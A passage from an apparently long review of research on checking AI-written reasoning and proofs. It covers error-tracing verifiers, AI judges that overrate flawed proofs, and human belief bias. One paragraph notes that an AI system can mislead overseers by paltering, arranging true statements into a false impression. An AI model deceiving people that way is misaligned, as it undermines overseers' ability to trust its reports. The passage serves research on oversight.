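| Recipes | 53.0 | 42.8 | 63.3 |
| DeltaBench | 38.1 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| PRMBench | 64.3 | 59.6 | 64.0 |

On chains of up to 50 symbolic steps, ARES scored at least 89, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40. On PRMBench it had no clear advantage over judging the whole argument at once, and with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it did worse (63.6 against 67.5). On DeltaBench it beat the whole-argument judge by a wide margin, but so did a simpler method that checks one step at a time and trusts everything before it. Dropping doubtful claims, as ARES does, added less than a point to the simpler method's score. You et al. say that natural data contain few propagated errors and that annotators did not always mark them. If so, these tests reveal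 little of what ARES adds, but the problem it solves may also be less common in practice than in ClaimTrees.

ARES did better in a test closer to an overseer's question. You et al. took pairs of PRMBench solutions, one original and one with inserted errors, and chose between them by the score of the last step alone. ARES chose the original 66% of the time, and the whole-argument judge did so 25% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, the judge probably gave the last steps of many pairs the same score. When the researchers instead averaged the scores of all the steps, the method that trusts all earlier steps chose the original 79% of the time, and ARES did so 73% of the time.

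The two methods can also disagree about a true conclusion. If PARC extracts step 5 as the premise for step 6 of the lamp argument, it marks step 6 as a propagated error. ARES would usually drop step 5 but keep steps 1 and 2, which establish a profit on their own, so it would give step 6 a high score. An overseer deciding whether to believe the conclusion needs the ARES score, because it measures how well the surviving claims support the statement. PARC's label describes the route the writer took, so an overseer needs it when deciding whether to reward the reasoning.

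### Rewriting a proof into modules

PARC and ARES leave the steps as the writer wrote them. In a research proof, a sentence may depend on a definition from several pages back or on an assumption that holds only within one part. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the proof first. The result is "pseudo-formal" because it copies the structure of a computer-checkable proof but uses ordinary mathematical language.

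Each module of the rewritten proof has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. One lamp module might have the premise "20 lamps remain, and each sells for £10", the conclusion "they bring in £200", and the multiplication as its proof. Two sets of links connect the modules. The first records which modules use the conclusions of others, and it must not be circular. The second records which modules inherit assumptions from a larger part of the proof, so that a phrase such as "let S be a vector space" applies where the writer meant it to.

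Verification then takes four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof. Another call compares the new version with the original and sends back any part that has changed the meaning.
2. In *block verification*, a model checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions it borrows from other modules are true.
3. A *calibrator*, which is another call to the model, compares the reported errors with the original proof. It throws out false alarms and decides which original steps are wrong.
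4. The whole process runs several times, and an error reported in any run counts.

The second stage tests local validity, so a module that reasons correctly from an earlier false conclusion will pass. The calibrator marks the later steps that depend on an error, as Hard2Verify's labels require.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early part shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and −d. A later part treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In the full solution the two statements are far apart and easy to confuse. Block verification put the first statement next to the proof that misused it, and the model found the error.

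On Hard2Verify, the set of competition solutions with a label on every step, Barkallah and colleagues compared block verification with a single call that judged the whole solution, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. After eight runs, each method had a recall of about 90%, but block verification flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution, so its precision was higher. The paper shows precision only as a curve, but if 70% of the single call's flags were right, for example, cutting the false ones by 28% would raise precision to about 76%. Block verification also caught many more of the flawed solutions, but its precision at that task was not always better.

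The researchers also tested both methods on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 and one run, block verification found 66% of the errors at a precision of 77%, and the single call found 54% at 76%, a difference of about three errors. A model decided which reports matched the referees' findings, and the researchers disagreed with two of the eight matches they checked. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

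The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered on Hard2Verify:

- A single call that read the rewritten proof did better than one that read the original, even without separate checks of the modules.
- Checking each original step alone, without rewriting, was far worse than every other version.
- Checking each original step with the whole solution in view produced fewer false alarms but missed more errors. It took about 56 calls per solution to match the recall of the single call.
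- Without the calibrator's judgement, the method did worse than the single call.

So splitting up the argument was not enough to improve the results. The model also needed the right premises for each part, and something had to filter out the false alarms that came from reading parts in isolation. The calibrator filters them by going back to the whole proof. This brings back some of the risk that later steps will make an early error look acceptable, though the calibrator at least starts from a list of specific objections.

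### Finding where an error began

All these methods tend to locate a mistake at the step where a check fails, which can be later than the step where the mistake was made. Suppose someone arguing about the lamps writes early on that "the lamps sold at £25 each", which sounds like a fair summary of the first 30 sales. A few steps later they write that all 40 lamps sold, so the shop took £1,000. A verifier that accounts for the ten cheap lamps will object to the £1,000. But the multiplication is correct, and the mistake was the earlier generalisation.

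*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error begins from the step where it becomes visible. Its method, PRO, checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the step follows from the question and the steps accepted so far. The outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, a model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again.

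The first step that still fails is where the error becomes visible. A model then proposes up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each to repair it, and repeats the two checks on the repaired version. It chooses the most likely origin using the results of the repairs and the rest of the argument.

The repair test can count against the true origin of an error if the next step is left unchanged, which is how Wang and colleagues appear to run it. Repairing step 3 of the lamp argument gives "10 lamps remain", but the next step still multiplies 20 by £10. The repaired step no longer supports the next one, so it fails the outgoing check even though the error began at step 3. The final choice can still be step 3, because the repairs are only one piece of evidence.

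Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 400 solutions to primary-school problems from ProcessBench. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, PRO located the first error in 77% of the flawed solutions, compared with 69% for PARC and 71% for a method that checks blocks of reasoning in order. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO tied with the in-order method at 68%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it tied at 81% with a method in which the judge reads the whole solution, but that method accepted only 79% of the correct solutions, while PRO accepted 95%.

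Medical reasoning was harder. A diagnosis can go wrong early and still lead to statements that sound plausible individually. Each cell below gives the share of flawed arguments in which the method found the first error, then the share of correct arguments it accepted.

| Judge | Whole argument | PARC | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18% / 99% | 25% / 88% | 40% / 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27% / 85% | 36% / 78% | 38% / 72% |
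| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% / 33% | 24% / 68% | 42% / 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% / 96% | 18% / 89% | 27% / 87% |

PRO found more of the errors' origins than PARC with every judge, but it also rejected more correct arguments. With Qwen2.5-72B, it scored less than 3 points higher than PARC on flawed arguments and nearly 6 points lower on correct ones. An overseer worried about being misled might accept that tradeoff, though PRO still missed most of the origins.

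The clearest evidence for the idea comes from sums over triangles of numbers, where the researchers could vary the length of the calculation. On the smallest triangles, PRO scored 98%, compared with 99% for the method that checks blocks in order. On the largest, PRO scored 57% and the other method 47%. This fits Wang and colleagues' prediction that PRO would help more when errors had more room to spread.

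A verifier can also stop an error before it spreads. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, run a computer algebra program while a model is still reasoning. Whenever the model completes an equation, the program compares the two sides numerically, in about 25 milliseconds. If they differ, it deletes anything written after the equation, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and made their answers 6% to 7% longer.

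This program would catch "40 − 30 = 20". But if the person arguing about the lamps had misread the number 20 from a stock list, the program would find nothing wrong, because 20 × £10 is £200. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings, bad strategies and valid calculations from a mistaken premise can go undetected.

### What breaks these methods

If PARC misses a link between a step and its premise, the step may look unsupported and lose credit it deserves. More dangerously, a step that rests on an error may get credit it doesn't deserve. Suppose the model doesn't list step 4 as a premise of step 5 and takes the £200 for a given fact. Step 5 then passes its checks, nothing connects it to step 3, and the £350 profit looks sound. The solutions in Mukherjee and colleagues' collection have about 11 links each. If a model has a 95% chance of finding each link, independently, it finds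 all 11 in about 57% of solutions. In a proof with 100 links, it would almost never find them all. The damage was small on the collection's short solutions, where giving three of the larger models the reference links instead of their own improved accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

Extra links can cause mistakes in the third stage. If the model wrongly links a sound step to a false one, the program marks the sound step as a propagated error. Such links are common on competition problems, where precision is near 70%. Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra links harmless because an unnecessary premise doesn't stop anyone from checking a step, but that reasoning applies to the second stage, not the third.

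A model that rewrites a proof may add a flaw, or it may repair one without anyone noticing, so that the verifier approves an argument the writer never made. Barkallah and colleagues forbid the model to fix, strengthen or omit anything, and they check the result. On Hard2Verify, however, verification goes ahead after three attempts even if the rewrite still fails the check. Skipping the check made results only slightly worse, so bad rewriting was probably not the main source of error there. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs in modules from the start, which would remove the need for rewriting.

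For a ten-step argument, the bound for ARES requires 265 runs. Many runs repeat the same question, so You et al. reused answers and needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of queries. Allowing a sampling error of 0.4 instead of 0.1 cuts the runs to 17 but lowers the PRMBench score from 64.0 to 59.5. Checking the 200 Hard2Verify solutions eight times each took about 35,000 calls and cost $264 with block verification, compared with 1,600 calls and $30 with the single-call method. More runs of the single-call method would not have closed the gap in precision, because each extra run can only add flags, including false ones.

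A graph of premises contains only what the writer put in, so checking it can miss omissions. In the lamp argument that leaves out £300 for delivery, every number in the profit calculation has a source and every link leads to a true statement. The argument would pass PARC. It would also pass ARES, which starts from the given facts and doesn't check whether they are complete. A pseudo-formal module has to state its assumptions, and stating "the lamps were the only cost" would expose the gap. But the writer never stated that assumption and a faithful rewriter must not add it, so the model that checks the module would have to detect that it is missing. In their instructions for labelling errors, Mukherjee and colleagues class missing conclusions and unworkable approaches as faults of the whole solution rather than of a particular step.

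A solution can have no false steps and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the task is to find the profit on the whole stock, and the solution is that 30 lamps cost £450 and sold for £750, so the profit was £300. Each step is true and follows from its premises, so there is no original error to trace, but £300 is the profit on only the first 30 lamps. Proofs can fail in the same way by adding an assumption, covering only one of the required cases, or establishing a weaker result. For their research problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore had a model compare what the proof establishes with what the problem required before running any other check.

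## Does partial credit make AI judges overrate flawed proofs?

A judge who knows which steps of a proof are sound still has to decide how much they are worth. Examiners do this with partial credit, a score for the useful work in a proof that doesn't succeed. AI judges tend to give weak proofs too much of it. Allowing partial credit doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the most lenient AI judges stay lenient when they can only pass or fail a proof, and most judges become much more accurate with a marking scheme for the problem.

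### How examiners give partial credit

A *marking scheme* lists the points to award or deduct for specific parts of a solution. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give one for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem is about a polynomial, an expression such as x³ − 2x + 5, and its roots, the values of x that make it zero. Contestants must prove that, under certain conditions, at least one root is not a real number. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It earns seven points:

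| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove a lemma (an intermediate result): such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and different | 2 |

The scheme also caps the total score at 5 points for a proof with a flawed lemma and at 3 for a proof that stops after the second part. Contestants get nothing for merely stating a theorem or trying a few examples.

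A partial proof of the lemma is worth 1 point, so a contestant who did everything else correctly would score 6 without the cap for a flawed lemma. Researchers often count a 6 as a pass, and the cap lowers it to 5.

The proof fails because it can't reach a contradiction without the lemma. Its score of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean that the theorem is 71% likely to be true. In a competition the score misleads nobody, because the examiners already know that the theorem is true. An overseer judging a new claim doesn't know whether the claim is true, and needs a separate verdict on whether the proof succeeds.

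Examiners may also give marks for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake, a practice that British schools call "error carried forward". In the lamp argument, an examiner might deduct a mark for "20 lamps remain" but give full marks for multiplying 20 by £10. The examiner is marking local validity, so the total can be high even though the answer of £350 is wrong.

How much credit a flawed proof gets usually depends on how far the mistake spreads. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts marked proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof scores 0.75 if it has one small, isolated mistake, 0.5 if a medium-sized mistake affects other parts of the proof, and 0.25 if a large early mistake invalidates the rest. Under one of the paper's marking schemes, a proof that quotes a wrong formula and then works correctly from it scores 0.75.

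### How lenient are AI judges?

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems from ten fields of mathematics. Five AI models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, tried to prove each one. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and seven AI judges then marked them using marking schemes the experts had refined. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allowed for a small oversight but not a logical error.

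| Judge | Passed, of all proofs | Passed, of proofs that experts failed | Failed, of proofs that experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other columns. GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed most closely with the experts overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs they failed. Experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

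DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed many bad proofs and failed more good ones than any other judge did. An overseer who checked only the overall pass rate would think DeepSeek-V3 was well calibrated.

The judges overrated proofs most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Llama 4 Maverick scored these proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, which extends calculus to complex numbers, some judges underrated proofs. Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower than the experts, and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted routine steps left implicit, while these judges required every step to be written out. This result may rest on few problems, because a separate check of 214 problems for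 solutions available online included only six from complex analysis. In algorithms, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored proofs slightly lower than the experts, by 0.07 and 0.05.

### Finding the flaw and giving credit anyway

AI judges sometimes describe a fatal error in their written explanations and still give the proof generous credit. In one problem, a model had to construct a function that met a condition for every number q other than a given number p. The judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, correctly explained that the function failed for every q below p and that the proposed repair could not work. It still gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of what the problem required. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, AI judges treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", so an error in one part doesn't affect the credit for the others.

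A score of 0.5 may be defensible in that case, and it is still a fail. Other scores are harder to defend. Some solutions contained only the problem statement and a message that the model had produced no text. Experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave one 0.5 and another 0.25. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof about an unrelated problem.

Proofs of false statements are the most worrying case for an overseer. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Experts gave 0 or 0.25 to answers that claimed to prove it, while nearly all the AI judges gave them 0.9. In another problem, about networks, half of the statement was false, and one model answered with a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample correct but gave the answer only 0.75 because the task was to prove the statement.

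These cases show that such mistakes happen, but Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how often. Human experts sometimes did something similar. One expert wrote that a solution was wrong because its construction was impossible, but gave it 0.75. Another said an answer was not a proof, but gave it 0.5 because the problem was so hard.

Scoring before explaining may also have contributed. In the main tests, judges gave a score before writing an explanation, so the explanation could not have changed the score. In some additional runs, they could write their analysis first. Gonzalez and colleagues report that judges often described serious flaws and still gave passing or overly generous scores, but the paper gives no separate results for the runs in which the analysis came first.

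The researchers also tested whether the grading scale caused the leniency by asking the judges for a simple pass or fail. The most lenient judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. This is the most direct evidence that partial credit does not cause the leniency, although the paper gives no figures for this test.

Presentation may explain a little of the overrating. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. Notation density accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their scores, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

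### What a marking scheme changes

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to find out what AI judges need to mark well. The 145 problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. When two experts marked the same proof, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time.

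The AI judges then marked the same proofs after being given a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points, on average, they gave above or below the experts' score.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
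| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge scored proofs too high when it had neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. Providing the marking scheme reduced this more than providing the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised every judge's scores again, perhaps because a proof that resembles the reference looks more complete than it is.

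Without the two documents, o3 overscored the worst proofs most, giving those that experts had scored 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave proofs that experts had scored 5 to 7 0.8 points less than it did with both documents. Its scores were therefore compressed towards the middle of the scale rather than uniformly too high. Ma and colleagues think the judge could not assess how far a proof had progressed. That would be especially difficult on problems it couldn't solve itself, and o3 did overscore on those problems, by 1.4 points.

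One proof from the Putnam, an American university competition, depended on an inequality that fails for some numbers. When o3 had both documents, it found this flaw and gave the proof 1 point. Without either, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most and found that 80% were polished proofs with a fundamental error.

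A second team found the same pattern with a different judge. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 90 of its own solutions to olympiad-level problems and 385 solutions by various models from MathArena, a website where human judges mark AI solutions to recent competitions. Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini almost never gave a score below 3 out of 7. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but not some progress from none. Its score was within one point of the human score for only 32% of the MathArena solutions, whereas giving every solution the most common score would have achieved 56%.

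Mahdavi and colleagues then had the model write a marking scheme before grading each solution. It grouped known solutions by approach, picked the group closest to the solution being graded, broke that approach into its main ideas and based the scheme on them. On MathArena, the best version of this method lowered the average error from 2.32 points to 1.26, while giving the model a similar reference solution without a scheme lowered it only to 2.27. On the 90 other solutions, the reference solution alone lowered the error from 1.76 to 1.58, and the best schemes lowered it to about 1.2.

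### Undercrediting with a marking scheme

Individual scores can be wrong even when the average bias is near zero. With both documents, o3's scores were still off by about one point on average. Ma and colleagues' final system, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3 and has an average error of 0.93 points. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

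ProofGrader gave some proofs too much credit because they resembled the marking scheme. They had the expected sections and lemmas, but the central claim was false. In other cases, it treated a fatal error as merely a missing justification and deducted too little.

Its undercrediting took three main forms:

- Some solutions began with a wrong approach and then started again with a valid proof. Human examiners marked the final argument, while ProofGrader deducted points for the abandoned one, sometimes leaving almost none.
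- In one solution, a mistaken final expression followed a correct analysis of several cases. ProofGrader counted the same error twice, once by withholding points for parts of the proof and again by deducting points for a major error. Partly correct solutions could end up with 0 this way.
- In a geometry proof, a mislabelled point led ProofGrader to treat all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven. Human examiners would have given high partial credit for this kind of proof.

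In the geometry case, sound later work lost its marks because of a trivial slip, which is the opposite of error carried forward. Telling the judge to apply the scheme more strictly doesn't solve this. Strict instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate, because these models had been too generous, but less accurate results came from o3, which began to score 0.30 points too low.

Despite its faults, partial credit helps in choosing among imperfect proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts scored them all. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a judge that could only mark proofs correct or incorrect. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. A pass/fail judge can't rank two proofs it puts in the same category. But an average of 4.14 means many of the chosen proofs were incomplete,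 so the highest-scoring proof in a group may still not establish its conclusion.

### Why changing the scheme made little difference in QEDBench

Gonzalez and colleagues also varied the marking scheme. Their *expert* scheme allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while their *course-specific* scheme penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first scheme and 0.67 under the second. The researchers conclude, more pessimistically, that the judge relies on its own standard for a good proof and that better instructions will not help much.

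However, Ma and colleagues compared having a scheme with having none, while Gonzalez and colleagues replaced one detailed scheme with another. Ma and colleagues also tested replacement schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by o3. The table gives the average error as a share of the full scale so that both sets of results can be compared.

| Scheme given to the judge | GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench | o3 on ProofBench |
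|---|---|---|
| The one that the experts used | 13% | 14% |
| A different one | 14% | 17% |
| None, and no reference solution | not tested | 24% |

On ProofBench, too, replacing the scheme had less effect than removing both the scheme and the reference solution. QEDBench therefore gives no reason to think that judges would do as well without a scheme.

The QEDBench comparison also can't show whether the stricter scheme improved the marking. The experts had used the more permissive scheme, so a judge that followed the stricter scheme perfectly would have disagreed with them more. If few proofs used the forbidden theorems, a small change might have been right. The judges became slightly stricter, though Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the proofs that experts had failed, down from 38.0%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 35.1% of them, down from 39.6%, but it also failed 16.1%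 of the good proofs, up from 12.3%.

A scheme can also give credit for the wrong things. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ProofBench schemes, and experts considered about 85% of the final ones reasonable. The experts' main complaint about earlier drafts was that they gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, without proving it or showing why it mattered. A judge who followed such a scheme faithfully would overcredit the proof. The drafts also tended to reward steps of the official solution, whereas a human examiner might reward a weaker version of the result reached by another route.

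A more basic limit on using grading schemes for oversight is that both teams wrote theirs for problems with known solutions. For a new research problem, nobody knows yet which lemma is essential or which approach can work, so it is much harder to say in advance what would count as partial progress.

### Newer judges and pass/fail verdicts

AI judges look better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on 5,062 proofs by AI models. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro's results on QEDBench imply that it agreed with the experts' pass/fail verdict on about 82% of proofs, but QEDBench's university-level material may have been harder to judge.

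Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested more recent models as judges of olympiad-style proofs. The judges had a reference solution and a general scoring guide, but no marking scheme for each problem. They could give only a 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

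The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 25 of the 143 proofs that humans had failed (17%) and failed 4 of the 57 they had passed (7%), so most of its mistakes were lenient. The 17% is well below GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% on QEDBench, but the proofs were different and the judges had reference solutions, so the gap doesn't show that newer judges are stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' harder test.

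Grayzel also combined three cheaper models, one of which tended to give too much credit and another too little. The table shows their results on 1,000 proofs, again calculated from the published scores.

| Rule for passing a proof | Passed, of proofs that humans failed | Failed, of proofs that humans passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B passes it | 28% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes it | 10% | 19% |
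| At least two of the three judges pass it | 16% | 9% |
| All three judges pass it | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all three to agree protected best against bad proofs, but it rejected more than a fifth of the good ones. Even with this rule, human examiners had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

The most recent test, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), is also about partial credit. The researchers took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that matched particular deductions in the marking schemes. An error in a fundamental step can lose points in several places, so a judge had to find the error and work out its consequences. Two experts marked the 48 resulting solutions and gave exactly the same score to 58% of them. Their agreement was 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for chance and counts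 large differences more than small ones. None of the 20 AI models agreed with the human scores that well.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the results by changing how the judge reached its score. A model first writes an argument for each possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair these arguments are, spending more effort on the promising and uncertain ones. Agreement with the human scores was 26.4% higher than with ProofGrader, and the marking error was 14% lower. But the test is small, and the problems and solutions had been public for over a year, so some of the models' training data may have included them.

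### When the scheme doesn't say

Even an official marking scheme can let examiners decide how to mark an important omission. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, studied essays for the Thai bar exam. The official scheme marks the conclusion and the reasoning separately. An essay with a wrong conclusion but good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points out of 10, while one with a right conclusion but unusable reasoning earns at most 1.

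In three essays, the writer reached the right conclusion about whether a company was bound by its director's actions, but left out the legal exception that decided the case. The marking scheme does not cover this. Two examiners treated the reasoning as good and gave 6 to 8 points, while the third treated it as unusable and gave 1 or 2.

Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave average scores at or near the generous level, only one came close to the strict examiner, and three fell in between. None consistently matched the strict examiner's scores. On ten other essays, where the marking scheme was clear, the AI judges and the examiners all gave similar marks.

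Three essays and one strict examiner are weak evidence of a general tendency, and the generous reading may be the better one. But using several AI judges would not have revealed that a qualified examiner considered the omission fatal. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that if developers choose judges by their agreement with the average examiner, they will tend to exclude any judge that shares the stricter view. An overseer who considers such an omission fatal has to say so in the scheme.

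## Are people misled by flawed reasoning that contains sound steps?

The Thai bar examiners disagreed about an omission even though they knew the law and had a marking scheme. Most people who read an AI model's reasoning have neither advantage. In experiments, they often accept flawed reasoning, especially when the conclusion seems believable or the flaw is an omission. Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an answer, but don't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

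### Belief bias

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly with *syllogisms*, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives two examples, which run roughly as follows:

- No cigarettes are cheap, but some addictive things are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap, but some cigarettes are. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

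Both arguments are valid, but the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is easy to believe and "some cigarettes are not addictive" is not. An invalid argument can also have a believable conclusion. One example is "No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion doesn't follow, because every addictive thing could be a cigarette and the premises could still be true.

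*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments with arguments like these. The table gives Futility Closet's figures for how often people accepted each kind.

| Conclusion | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

People accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, and equally often when it was believable. So they could tell good logic from bad, but this affected their answers only when they doubted the conclusion. In all three experiments, Evans and colleagues found that belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones.

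Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations of belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Under *selective scrutiny*, people look at the conclusion and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Under *misinterpreted necessity*, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. If misunderstanding were the whole problem, clearer instructions should remove the bias. In *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986), extended instruction did not remove it, and the results fitted selective scrutiny better. In an experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, belief bias also survived instructions stressing logical necessity, although Newstead and colleagues had found otherwise.

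Participants in the 1983 experiments also described their thinking aloud. Lambell, Evans and Handley report in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that those who began with the premises reasoned better and showed less belief bias than those who began with the conclusion. An overseer might therefore do better to judge the steps before looking at the answer. But people who already reason well may simply be more likely to start with the premises, in which case changing the order wouldn't help anyone else.

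### Misleading people with true statements

*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. Suppose the lamp shop paid £300 for delivery, and someone asks the owner whether the lamps made money. The owner replies that the whole stock cost £600 and that the first 30 lamps alone brought in £750. Both statements are true, but the listener will probably conclude that the shop made a profit, when it lost £50. An AI system can mislead people in the same way, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

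The order of true and false statements may also affect whether people are misled. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) describes two survey experiments with messages about sustainable living and genetically modified organisms. People believed a false claim more when a true claim came before it, even if the two had no logical connection. When the false claim came first, they believed the whole message less. The proposed explanation is that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and puts the reader in a mood to agree.

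*Save the Good Prefix* found that wrong solutions by AI models usually begin with correct steps. If the half-truth effect carries over to longer arguments, those correct steps would make the later mistakes easier to miss. But this is a guess, because the messages in the half-truth experiments were much simpler than a mathematical solution.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested something closer to an overseer's problem. They took GPT-5's explanations for 15 critical-thinking questions and, in seven, made the final conclusion wrong but left the reasoning steps intact. Twenty-four working professionals judged whether each response was correct. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged correctly.

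| Conclusion | Short explanation | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |

When the conclusion was wrong, people who read short or long explanations did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even though the steps they read did not support the conclusion. The evidence that medium-length explanations helped more is weak, because each length group contained about five explanations, only two or three of them flawed on average, and the margins of error overlap.

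### Finding the faulty step

A reader has to check the links between an argument's steps and its conclusion to notice that they don't match. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they decided whether short proofs were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

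People without that training can often find the mistake in easy material. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to primary-school word problems. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Some read the solutions as plain text. Others used an interactive version, which showed text with colour-coded numbers, lines of pseudo-code, or a graph linking each result to the numbers used to calculate it.

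| Format | Verdicts correct | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

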